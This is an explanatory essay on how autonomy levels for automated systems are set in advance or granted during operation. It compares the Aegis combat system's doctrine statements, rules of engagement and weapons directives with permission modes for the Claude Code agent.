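# Setting an AI System's Autonomy in Advance or Granting It During Operation

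## What is decided when an autonomy level is set

An autonomy level is the set of actions a system may take without asking a person, together with the conditions on each action. Whoever deploys a machine that can act by itself has to choose one. They can set it as a standing policy before the machine starts work, or someone can grant permission during the work in response to events. Armed forces have faced this question for decades. Most other organisations first faced it with the arrival of AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages.

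*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), relying on a 1992 description, lists three modes for the US Navy's Aegis combat system, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the shot, but a person has to press the fire button. In fully automated mode, the ship's defences act without anyone pressing a button, because an incoming missile may leave the operator too little time.

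The newer case is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and some of those commands delete things. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode, in which the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions in the developer's place. The stakes are far higher on a warship, but in both cases somebody has decided which actions the system can take without asking first.

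### Why a level is a set of actions

Engineers often picture autonomy as a single scale. The best-known version, from 1978, has ten steps. At step 1 the computer offers no help, at step 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at step 10 it ignores the human.

A scale like this can rate one function at a time, but a single number can't describe a whole machine. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give the example of THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its designers automated information gathering, analysis and decision selection to a fairly high degree, but left the execution of the action under human control. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, go further and call it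 meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. A toaster and a land mine both run on simple switches with no human involved once they are active, but their tasks are so different that nobody would regulate them the same way.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing Flexible Interaction between Humans and Automation*, kept the word "level" but redefined it as a pattern of roles and authorisations tied to particular tasks, which is much the same as a set of permitted actions. A level for a coding agent might allow it to open any file in the project, edit files that have a saved earlier version, and delete only files it created, but not to use the network. For a warship, the permitted actions might depend on the speed, height and direction of an approaching object. An Aegis crew enters such conditions as if-then rules known as doctrine statements.

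The conditions matter as much as the list of actions, mainly because some actions can be undone and others cannot. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, class deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible and drafting an email as reversible. Asking a person first does not make a deletion reversible. As *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a system's designer decides whether a human must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself.

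An agent's autonomy level is also separate from its ability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but must still get it signed off. They use one five-step scale for what an agent can do and another for what the company allows it to do. The agent's capability limits how much autonomy it can be given. Within that limit, the company chooses a level based on risk, reversibility and who will answer for mistakes. It deliberately gave one of its own data engineering agents less autonomy than the agent's capability would have allowed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same point by showing how a developer could run the same agent on the same user request at five different levels of autonomy.

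### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the debate about weapons, and increasingly about software, uses a shorthand for a person's role in an action. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human "on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it. Scharre and Horowitz add "out of the loop" for systems that a person cannot stop once they are running.

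Aegis has a human in the loop for firing in its "automatic special" mode and a human on the loop in its fully automated mode. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had fielded or were developing defensive weapons with a human-on-the-loop mode for attacks too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that US policy doesn't require a human either in or on the loop. Claude Code in Manual mode has a human in the loop for most actions that change anything.

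A person on the loop has less control than the phrase suggests. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the people supervising a fast defensive weapon may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can shut the system down afterwards. This kind of supervision limits how many mistakes the system makes but may not prevent the first one.

### Who sets the level, when, and who can change it

The loop terms describe how a single action is approved. They don't specify who chose that arrangement, when they chose it, or whether anyone can change it later. People tend to conflate these questions, which causes much confusion.

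Several parties usually help set an autonomy level. Anthropic decides which modes Claude Code has, a company that buys it decides which of those modes its staff may use, and the developer picks one for the task at hand. Weapons have a similar chain from designer to commander to operator. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system reaches the field. If so, the designer has settled part of the level before any commander considers it.

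When a decision about autonomy is made is easy to confuse with how much autonomy it grants. In the framework of Zheng and colleagues, people make their decisions earlier as the agent gets more autonomy. At the middle level, they supervise the agent as it works. At the level above, they specify goals and guardrails beforehand and approve no individual steps. At the top level, they write the policy and leave the agent to operate within it. This pattern is common because a system that never asks for approval needs its instructions early. But a decision made in advance can also withhold autonomy, as does a rule that an agent may never delete a file.

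Setting an autonomy level also involves deciding who can change it once work has begun. An advance setting is a pre-commitment only if it is fixed before operation so that those present later cannot easily change it. Many settings that look like policy do not meet this condition. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a developer using Claude Code in a terminal moves from one mode to the next by pressing Shift+Tab. Some sessions show a notice that auto mode is not the organisation's default, but the same notice names the keys that switch modes. Such a default expresses the organisation's preference but hardly binds the developer.

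An autonomy level can be fixed for some people and not for others. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a line in a company's managed settings that disables auto mode in the terminal and in a popular code editor. Developers cannot override the setting, though an administrator can remove it by deleting the line. At the extreme, weapons such as the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile have a level that is fixed for everyone after launch. The missile, which the US Navy fielded in the 1980s and never used in combat, flew to the area where a ship was expected and began to search if it found none. Even the person who had fired it could not change its instructions in flight.

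Runtime escalation, by contrast, means granting a system more permission while it is working, in response to a request or a change in circumstances. A developer who approves an agent's request to run a command escalates for that action only, while one who presses Shift+Tab to reach auto mode escalates for everything that follows. Permission can also shrink during operation. Work notes that Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defence system can both revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

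### Predictability and responsiveness

Setting an AI system's autonomy in advance lets others know beforehand what the system will do, but its permissions may not keep up with events. Granting autonomy during operation makes the permissions more responsive to events, at the risk of making the system less predictable.

A system's predictability depends little on how closely a person supervises it. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, had wide and lethal permissions. It listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one with no human involved. According to Work, friendly submarines could still stay safe because their crews would know where the minefields were and keep away.

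A system can lose this quality even under much tighter supervision. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a hypothetical system that takes over whenever an operator's performance drops below a set point. If performance hovers around that point, control may pass back and forth every few seconds, and the operator struggles to keep track of who is responsible for the task. The review cites research which found that operators monitor mode changes poorly and are often unaware of them.

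Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a costly loss of responsiveness in finance. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a new automated system that failed to register its completed orders, so it kept placing them again. The developers had built no way to turn it off, and engineers needed 45 minutes to halt it. By then it had made 4 million trades and lost a net $460 million, more than the firm's $365 million in assets.

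Knight's loss also shows a limit of fixing permissions in advance. Everyone at the firm could have known what the software was allowed to do, yet nobody expected what it did. Setting an autonomy level beforehand lets people know what a system may do, but its behaviour within those permissions is only as predictable as the system. This is a reason for caution with anything as complicated as a language model.

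O'Hara and Higgins describe this choice for control rooms, where designers can divide the work between operator and machine in advance or let operators divide it as they go. Setting the division in advance makes roles clear and lets operators train for each arrangement, but the arrangements are general and may not suit the situation that arises. Operators who set the division themselves can tailor it precisely, but this takes effort, and training cannot cover every arrangement they might create.

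Spending more can sometimes provide more of both. The US military developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that would search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but decided not to field it because officials feared that it would hit the wrong target as the search grew longer or wider. A data link would have let a person intervene but, according to Work, would also have added cost and created new vulnerabilities.

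### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, debated changes of control during operation long before coding agents existed. They distinguish adaptable automation, in which the person changes the level, from adaptive automation, in which the system does. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* reports a driving-simulator experiment with a simple version of each. The driver of one car pressed a button to change how strongly the steering responded, while another car changed the setting based on where it was on the road. Shift+Tab in Claude Code is adaptable automation.

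Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe the choice between the two kinds as a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. Deciding when to hand over a task adds to a person's work, and Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) observe in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* that this can fall on pilots who are already overtaxed. A system that decides for itself spares people this work but may surprise them.

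The experiments do not settle which drawback is worse. In one that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report, military air traffic controllers used an aid for planning aircraft descents. Their workload was lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time. This supports adaptive automation over a fixed setting, but it does not show whether the controllers should have switched the aid on and off themselves. The laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews do address that question, with mixed results. People managed resources more efficiently in one study when they turned the automation on themselves, and another found a slight disadvantage when the computer did it. But tired people were less likely to turn it on when they should have, and leaving the choice to people seemed to work less well when the workload changed abruptly. *Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis,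 finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload, and that opaque or badly timed switching can erode trust.

In adaptive automation, the decision to transfer control is often made in advance, even though control shifts during the work in both kinds. Inagaki writes the typical trigger as a rule that if a certain event occurs, a certain function passes to the machine. Somebody wrote that rule earlier, and it covers only the events they foresaw. For example, some combat aircraft carry a system that warns the pilot to pull up when a crash into the ground is imminent, and takes over the controls if the pilot does not react. Engineers decided before take-off that the system would do this.

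## Writing the rules in advance: doctrine statements in the Aegis system

On a US warship with the Aegis combat system, the crew writes many of the system's rules, called doctrine statements, before each deployment, and the captain decides when to switch them on. By contrast, engineers write the rule that pulls a combat aircraft up before it hits the ground, and it is the same for every pilot of that aircraft. Aegis crews have worked with doctrine statements since the 1980s, long enough to learn which parts of the job they can check in advance and which still surprise them.

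### From radar contact to missile launch

The US Navy built Aegis because it feared that Soviet ships and bombers might fire so many cruise missiles at an aircraft carrier and its escorts, almost at once, that the weapons of the time could not stop them. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the sea-based Aegis programme at the US Missile Defense Agency, explains this in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a public talk co-hosted by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Fast reaction was therefore one of the founding design principles, and Druggan traces the system's automation to it. The Navy first fielded Aegis in 1983, and about 90 of its ships had it when Druggan spoke in 2021.

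*Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, divides Aegis into nine elements, including the radar, the launchers and the missiles. The radar searches in every direction and can follow more than 100 objects at once. When it detects something, the computers open a track, a running record of that object's position and movement. A computer element called Command and Decision then sorts the track by where the object is, how it is moving and whether it seems friendly or hostile.

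Montgomery (2019), a serving Navy commander, writes in the Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine* that if a tracked object looks hostile, Aegis can calculate how to hit it, choose a weapon and launch a missile without any human action.

Part of the sorting depends on a radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship sends a coded challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Both civilian airliners and military aircraft reply, but an incoming missile does not.

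People follow all of this on consoles in the ship's combat information centre. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) describes an eleven-person air-defence team on a cruiser that coordinates the defence of a group of ships. One member runs the radar, another sends IFF challenges to unknown aircraft and warns them when told to, and another fires the missiles when ordered. The tactical action officer leads the ship's team.

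Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Paul Scharre for *Army of None* that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But a team of ten or twelve people who are also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats can miss something.

The crew uses doctrine statements to pass some of that work to the machine. An operator types these if-then rules into Command and Decision at a console. Druggan notes that crews also use doctrine for tasks that don't involve weapons, such as identifying contacts and controlling what appears on their displays.

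### How a crew prepares its doctrine

Work on doctrine statements starts months before a ship deploys. According to Galluch in *Army of None*, a doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis studies the planned missions, the intelligence assessments and the region. The crew learns which missiles and aircraft it is likely to meet there and how they fly, then writes general doctrine statements and others for specific threats, some of which set where the radar concentrates. The board recommends a set of statements to the captain, who approves it.

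The crew also groups statements into packages. Non-saturation doctrine is for when the team can look at each possible threat carefully. Saturation doctrine is for an attack with more missiles than the team can handle, and Galluch would have it ready to activate with a single button. Before relying on a package, the crew checks how its statements overlap and whether together they defend the ship as intended.

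When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests the weapons doctrine again against the real traffic. It disables the weapons, switches the statements on and watches for anything there that would have made the system fire in peacetime. A statement that worked well in home waters may match a harmless flight here. Montgomery adds that crews should update their statements whenever they move to another region, because a destroyer must plan for Chinese missiles in the western Pacific and Iranian ones in the Persian Gulf.

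The doctrine statements usually stay off. Galluch described sailing in the Gulf for months with no active weapons doctrine but with a tested set ready. Activating it takes seconds, but only the captain may do so, or the tactical action officer on watch if the captain has delegated that authority in written orders.

This procedure sets the autonomy level in two steps. The crew decides what a rule will permit while there is time to debate and test it, and when danger is close, the captain decides whether the rule applies. Active doctrine works as a pre-commitment for most of the watch team, who have no authority to change it, but it hardly binds the captain. A captain who activates a package during a fight is raising the system's autonomy at runtime, though the extra autonomy comes from rules the crew has already examined.

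It also matters that Aegis crews write the rules they operate under. In 2003, by contrast, crews of the Army's Patriot system chose among a few modes with rules that others had written years before. Scharre argues that Aegis automation captures the captain's intent, while Patriot's captured the intent of its designers and testers.

### One statement and three contacts

Doctrine statements can test only a short list of things. Montgomery takes the list from John Gersh, who wrote about doctrine in the *Naval Engineers Journal* in 1987:

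- position, meaning range, bearing, altitude and map coordinates
- movement, meaning course, speed, whether the object is approaching, and how close it will come to the ship
- the identity on the track, such as friend or hostile
- the response to an IFF challenge
- category, meaning air, surface or subsurface

The list has no entry for a pilot's intent, so a crew has to express "this is attacking us" through measurements that usually go with an attack.

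Suppose a crew writes this statement: if an object is in the air, within 20 nautical miles, below 1,000 feet and flying faster than 400 knots, will pass within 2 nautical miles of the ship, and has given no valid IFF reply, fire at it automatically. The statement, its numbers and the three contacts in the table are invented.

| Condition | Enemy missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
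| In the air | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Within 20 nautical miles | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Below 1,000 feet | 50 | 22,000 | 800 |
| Faster than 400 knots | 560 | 430 | 480 |
| Will pass within 2 nautical miles | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| No valid IFF reply | No reply | Civilian reply | No reply, because of a fault |
| What the system does | Fires, correctly | Holds fire, correctly | Fires, wrongly |

The missile meets every condition. The airliner is close, fast and heading almost straight for the ship, but it does not meet the altitude and IFF conditions, so the ship would fire on it only if both measurements were wrong. The fighter is flying low and fast towards its carrier, much as a missile would, and only its IFF reply could distinguish it from one. When that reply fails, the system follows the statement as written and the ship fires on a friendly aircraft.

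Something close to this has happened, although a person made the decision. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 as it came in to land on its carrier. The crew had mistaken it for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni force that had been attacking the carrier's group that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently, and that the watch team did not know it was down. The Navy later found a related software fault across its ships. The investigators also blamed poor training, missed procedures and the captain's judgment, so better IFF alone might not have saved the aircraft. But a doctrine statement like the invented one would have lacked the same IFF data, and nobody aboard would have known to switch the statement off.

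The crew could fix the statement by lowering its ceiling to 200 feet. The fighter at 800 feet would then be safe, but a missile cruising at 300 feet would no longer trigger an automatic shot. A low ceiling also doesn't suit missiles that dive from high altitude, like those that Soviet bombers carried. The crew would need a second statement for those, and perhaps a third for the airspace around the carrier, so the set of statements would keep growing even though each change is sensible.

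### The four modes

A doctrine statement about weapons also has to specify how much of the engagement the system carries out. *Army of None* describes four settings. In Manual, a person directs the engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer does some of the calculations needed to hit the target, called the firing solution, and the operator decides whether to fire. In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but a person still has to act before the missile launches. In Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that meets the conditions unless a person stops it.

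Scharre watched Galluch's sailors use these settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute from the order to target the track. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds.

In a public CSIS discussion, the moderator listed the modes as "manual, semi auto, auto, auto special". Druggan, who was in charge of the system, confirmed the names by describing each mode in turn, with Auto-Special as the fully automatic one. Inagaki's older account used "automatic special" for a mode in which a person still presses the fire button. Druggan's and Galluch's usage is the safer guide because both worked with the system.

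It is unclear whether Aegis's auto setting always keeps a human in the loop. Scharre writes that Auto SM does, but Druggan said that in auto the system "in some cases can push the button". Druggan may have been speaking loosely, or the settings may differ between versions of the software. Comparisons between Aegis and other systems should therefore rest on what each mode permits rather than on its name.

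The four modes are settings for individual doctrine statements, so the ship as a whole need not be in any one mode. A captain can apply Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which leave less time to react, and can activate the statements separately or together.

Crews seem to rarely use the most automatic setting. The people Montgomery interviewed thought a commander would allow it only if the ship and crew were in mortal danger. Galluch similarly spoke of a "kill or be killed" situation. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops the Aegis software, says in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* that the system itself could in theory have run fully autonomously from the first day. He thinks how autonomously it runs depends on how much the crew trusts it.

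### The Fire Inhibit Switch

Crews have one control that works even if the doctrine is wrong, a physical, key-operated switch called the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is inserted, a red light comes on and the ship's weapons stay disabled. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and allows the weapons to fire. If the light is red or the key is out, no voltage can reach the missiles to ignite them, regardless of how the software classifies a contact.

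This makes it safe to test weapons doctrine at sea. The crew can run even an Auto-Special statement against passing airliners and see whether the system would have fired.

The switch also changes how a fully automatic mode works in practice. In the simulator, Galluch's team activated Auto-Special with the key still at red. Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn it to green only when a simulated threat appeared. The system fired, and the officer immediately turned the key back. In another run, the team let the missile launch and then destroyed it in flight with an abort command. Scharre had expected the sailors to sit back and watch, but one of them kept a hand on the key throughout.

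Montgomery concludes that this deliberate break turns a system with a human on the loop into one with a human in the loop. That is right in that nothing fires until a person acts, but turning the key authorises the system, while the light is green, to fire at anything that matches an active Auto-Special statement, including a contact that nobody has noticed yet. The officer in the simulator kept this authorisation narrow by leaving the key at green for only a few seconds.

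A doctrine statement can distinguish a missile from an airliner, but it depends on correct software and radar data. The key can't make that distinction because it enables or disables all the weapons together, but it works even when the software is wrong. Keeping the key off also delays the ship's response. Montgomery's paper opens with a fictional attack in which a destroyer with its key off has less than five seconds of warning and is lost.

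### Checking one rule and foreseeing seventy-five

A single doctrine statement is unusually easy to check because it tests a few measurable quantities. An officer can read it at a desk and work out whether a given contact would match, as in the table above. The logic is also deterministic, so the same data and active statements always produce the same result. If a test produces a bad response, the crew can find the condition that caused it and change the number.

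In the 1980s the Navy's engineering command for ships set up a Doctrine Working Group to standardise how combat systems used doctrine statements. According to Gersh, whose article Montgomery quotes at length, a central aim was to make a ship's response to a tactical situation predictable to both its crew and the commanders responsible for the wider force.

Gersh also saw why the aim was hard to meet. One statement may set a track's identity, and another may use that identity to determine whether the system fires. The outcome can also depend on details inside the computer, such as when it makes each comparison and which statement takes priority in a conflict. Gersh wrote that these details "can at times produce unexpected results".

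Suppose the crew, to protect returning fighters, adds a rule to the invented statement that identifies any aircraft flying slower than 500 knots in the carrier's return corridor as a friend. It then amends the firing rule to spare friends. The fighter from the table, at 480 knots, is now safe even with a broken IFF transponder. But so is an enemy missile coming down the corridor at 490 knots, because the first rule labels it a friend and the second therefore spares it. An officer reviewing each rule separately could easily approve both.

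The system may still make the original mistake and shoot at the fighter if the computer compares it with the firing rule before the identification rule has labelled it. To foresee this, the crew would have to know the order in which the computer makes its comparisons, which is not given in either statement.

Two rules are still manageable, but a ship might have as many as seventy-five, as Michael Lindemann of the Naval Surface Weapons Center noted in a 1987 reply to Gersh in the same journal. He saw no simple way for a commander or operator to understand the whole active set and what it might do. Seventy-five rules make 2,775 possible pairs, not counting chains of three or more. Most pairs will be unrelated, but the crew has to establish which ones are related.

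Three decades later, Montgomery heard much the same complaint. The combat systems operators she interviewed did not trust Aegis enough to let it run with a human only on the loop, and she attributes much of this distrust to their poor understanding of how the statements interact inside the machine. This is thin evidence of how common the distrust is, because she cites only one officer for the finding, though that officer had taught air defence at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers and run the combat systems on an Aegis destroyer. The finding is more credible than one interview would make it, because it matches what Gersh and Lindemann had predicted from the system's design.

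The operators also distrusted the system because radar makes mistakes in turbulent air and near coastlines, where it can register objects that do not exist or miss real ones. Better rules would not fix this, because a doctrine statement can only test sensor data. Even if a crew understood all seventy-five rules perfectly, the system could still fire at a false contact.

Some of the reluctance was more about responsibility than reliability. Montgomery's interviewees regarded the decision to use lethal force as the commanding officer's own. Druggan similarly writes that the commanding officer is accountable for any weapon that leaves the ship and cannot blame an algorithm for a mishap. An officer who will answer for a shot has good reason to want to make the decision, even if the machine would get it right more often.

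Montgomery argues that distrust should not decide the question, because people under pressure also make serious errors, and using them to compensate for a system they do not trust becomes more dangerous as missiles get faster. Calfee and Rowe, by contrast, thought in 2004 that air defence varies too much with geography, environment and tactics for full automation to be safe, though they accepted that modern missiles can outpace a human team. The disagreement is partly about how much of that variation a crew can cover with rules written beforehand, and Gersh's warning suggests that writing more rules creates other problems.

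Calabrese told The War Zone that newer versions of Aegis can show operators probabilities, or the rationale behind the system's choices, so that they can overrule it. Lockheed Martin has a commercial interest in promoting this feature, but it would clearly be useful to someone watching an engagement. It would be less useful to the officers on the review board, who need to know months earlier what the whole set of rules will do in situations that have not arisen. Calabrese also concedes that events often move too fast for an operator to be in the loop, which leaves little time to read a rationale.

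Testing with the weapons disabled remains the best check a crew has on how the rules work together, because it runs all of them on the actual ship. *Army of None* points out its main weakness, which is that the test shows how the doctrine responds to peacetime traffic, but the crew needs the doctrine for war. The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, is similarly limited. It requires writers to describe how doctrine affects the ship's first response to "any normally expected threat". A crew can prepare thoroughly for expected threats and still meet a mixture of friendly aircraft, airliners and missiles that it never tested the doctrine against.

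## Deciding who may change the level: rules of engagement and weapons control

A captain who switches on Aegis doctrine statements is using authority granted by higher command. The rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom a military may use force, set the limits of that authority. Armed forces write these rules before an operation and also decide in advance who may change them and how, so a commander at sea who needs more freedom has an established procedure for seeking it.

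### Standing rules and self-defence

US forces operating abroad start from the Standing Rules of Engagement (CJCSI 3121.01B), which took effect in 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly declassified copy after a records request. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, still described the 2005 text as current.

The rules are permissive by default. Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic they have, unless a specific restriction forbids it or it needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander, who might be in charge of all US forces in a region. A companion set of rules covers operations inside the US, such as helping civil authorities. Under those rules, commanders need the Secretary's permission for any weapon or tactic not already approved. The department therefore applies the stricter default where its mistakes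 would harm US citizens.

Mission orders cannot take away a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, although commanders may limit when individual members of the unit defend themselves. A ship under attack can therefore fire back in self-defence without waiting for a message from headquarters, which matters most when communications are down.

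A hostile act is usually plain, but hostile intent is harder to judge. The instruction defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate. It gives examples of behaviour that might show intent, but states that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". Before firing on an aircraft in self-defence, commanders should consider whether it is civilian and whether the pilot might be lost, in distress or defecting.

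An Aegis doctrine statement is a list of this kind, so a crew that lets the system fire in self-defence is using a few fixed numbers in place of a judgment that the standing rules deliberately leave open. That may be the right choice against a missile seconds away, but the crew should make it knowingly.

The problem becomes easier once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile. US units may then engage that force without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent. In the handbook's words, the basis for engagement "shifts from conduct to status". This suits machines better, since recognising a type of warship is easier than working out what its captain intends. The declaration is also one of the largest grants of authority a force can receive during an operation, and few people have the power to make it.

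### Asking for wider authority

Commanders adjust the standing rules through supplemental measures, numbered options in the instruction. Measures 001 to 099 cover actions that need the Secretary's approval. Measures 100 to 599 let commanders limit the use of force. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, the measures reserved for the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander generally permit something otherwise restricted, while those delegated to lower commanders are all restrictive.

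Tightening the rules is therefore much easier than loosening them. A commander at any level may restrict what the Secretary has approved and need only report the restriction upwards as soon as practicable, but must ask before using any of the reserved permissions. For the people on the scene, the rules are a pre-commitment only against loosening.

Suppose the commander of a group of ships wants to use a tactic that only the Secretary can approve. The request goes up to the combatant commander, who submits it to the Secretary through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer. If the Secretary agrees, the permission comes back down as a supplemental measure. The instruction has an eight-page appendix of message formats and examples. Under the handbook, lawyers should consult the formats before requesting or authorising a measure. Standard messages presumably help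 prevent misunderstandings about what the Secretary approved.

The new permission also has to reach the people who will use it. The handbook warns that the rules may be "quite fluid" in the first few days of an operation, and it advises military lawyers to have every message about the rules brought to them immediately. A ship that misses a message may hold fire when it is free to shoot, or keep using a permission that a superior has withdrawn.

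Countries in a coalition may also understand self-defence differently. If the coalition's rules seem to conflict with the US right of self-defence, US forces refer the question up their chain of command and follow their own rules until they get an answer. This interim rule is worth copying, because a procedure for resolving doubts is incomplete unless it specifies what to do while waiting.

Other countries can draw on the *Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2009) from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy. A professor at the US Naval War College started the project, and Commander Alan Cole of the Royal Navy was among the officers who prepared the text. They meant it as a common reference for any nation to use in training or operations. In multinational exercises, legal and political advisers can go through draft rules one by one and make a table showing where their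 countries agree and where they will have trouble.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

A request to the Secretary of Defense is too slow for a unit tracking an aircraft. Air defenders use a quicker control called weapons control status, a commander's standing order on which targets they may engage. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an essay on autonomous weapons, defines the three settings. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

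Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat a contact that nobody can identify. The crew has to let it come closer under weapons tight but may shoot it down under weapons free. By choosing between them, the commander decides whether the crew or the contact bears the risk of that uncertainty.

Changing the status is a runtime escalation, but the force defined each status long before. A commander can move a battery from tight to free with a very short order because everyone on the battery learned in training what "free" permits. The commander can also give units different statuses, depending on the mission and the threat each one faces.

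### Weapon postures

Weapons control status applies to targets. In the 1990s the US Navy introduced a separate numbered scale for how close a ship's weapons are to being able to fire. According to *Weapon System Postures*, one of a set of Navy training slides that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, the scale gives crews a standard way to work out what they must do to ready a weapon and which safeguards they must relax to fire it.

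The postures run from 3 to 1, with 1 the closest to firing. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1* describes a ship whose mechanical and electrical firing devices are in place. The command may set the ship's fire control system to track and engage automatically, and the watch team has little left to do before a launch. But according to the instructor's note, no weapon can fire from any of the three postures until an operator moves the system into what the note calls a more tactical mode. This step serves the same purpose as the key on an Aegis ship.

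A fleet can also set the postures separately for each kind of threat. FAS's *Battle Group Operations* gives an example from the Navy's 5th Fleet in which weapons against aircraft and surface ships are in posture 1 and those against submarines are in posture 2.

The slides' boldest claim is that, for the first time in history, a group commander had a widely accepted method for ordering every ship into "some KNOWN state of weapons readiness". If the method worked, it was a real gain, because a commander responsible for several ships needs to know what each could do in the next minute. One number is much quicker to send and check than a separate description for each ship.

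The rest of the slides suggest a more modest achievement. The 5th Fleet slide says that "all" battle groups used the postures, but with the correction "most" added in brackets. FAS's *Ship Systems Configuration* warns officers that they may still see battle orders built on other tables. More seriously, the restrictions were mainly for peacetime. The instructors expected a heightened alert to take ships out of the postures, and they recommended an extra "TACTICAL" setting for that situation. A group commander could therefore have relied less on the known state as a fight approached.

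To address this gap, the instructors advised captains to put pre-planned responses in their battle orders, which they considered an excellent way to ready weapons when a ship has to go quickly from peaceful surroundings to combat. To invent an example, the orders might say that if a hostile radar locks onto the ship, the watch team moves the air-defence weapons to the tactical setting, calls the captain and fires decoys without waiting for a reply. The crew then doesn't have to agree on the first steps while a missile is in the air.

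According to the notes kept by FAS, captains should also state in the same orders how much latitude the tactical action officer has over releasing weapons. Leaving this vague does not really reserve the decision for the captain, because the officer on watch will make it alone if an attack comes while the captain is asleep.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Rules of engagement control the people who use weapons. Since 2012 the US has also had a policy on what an autonomous weapon must be able to do before anyone may use it. The second version of this policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.

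The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requires an informed human decision before the use of force, which someone can make well before the weapon picks its target. The directive does not say that a human must be "in the loop", although many people, including senior defence officials, have read it that way. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional.

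Horowitz illustrates this with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch on an automatic mode when there are too many threats to follow. Commanders exercise judgment when they authorise the gun's use, and operators do so when they switch on the automatic mode. A future missile might search for its own target where no signal can reach it, so nobody could call it back. Horowitz thinks using such a missile would also satisfy the directive, because a commander authorised the force and an operator launched the missile.

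On this reading, "appropriate" is so flexible that it rules out little by itself. A clause on time and place sets a more concrete limit. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2012 version limited only time. In Scharre's view, the addition of area means that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time or area.

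The clause gives the weapon a permission that expires, an idea that also applies to software agents. It sets the limits before launch and specifies what happens when the weapon reaches them. But a weapon without a working radio link can't be given more time, so it must stop.

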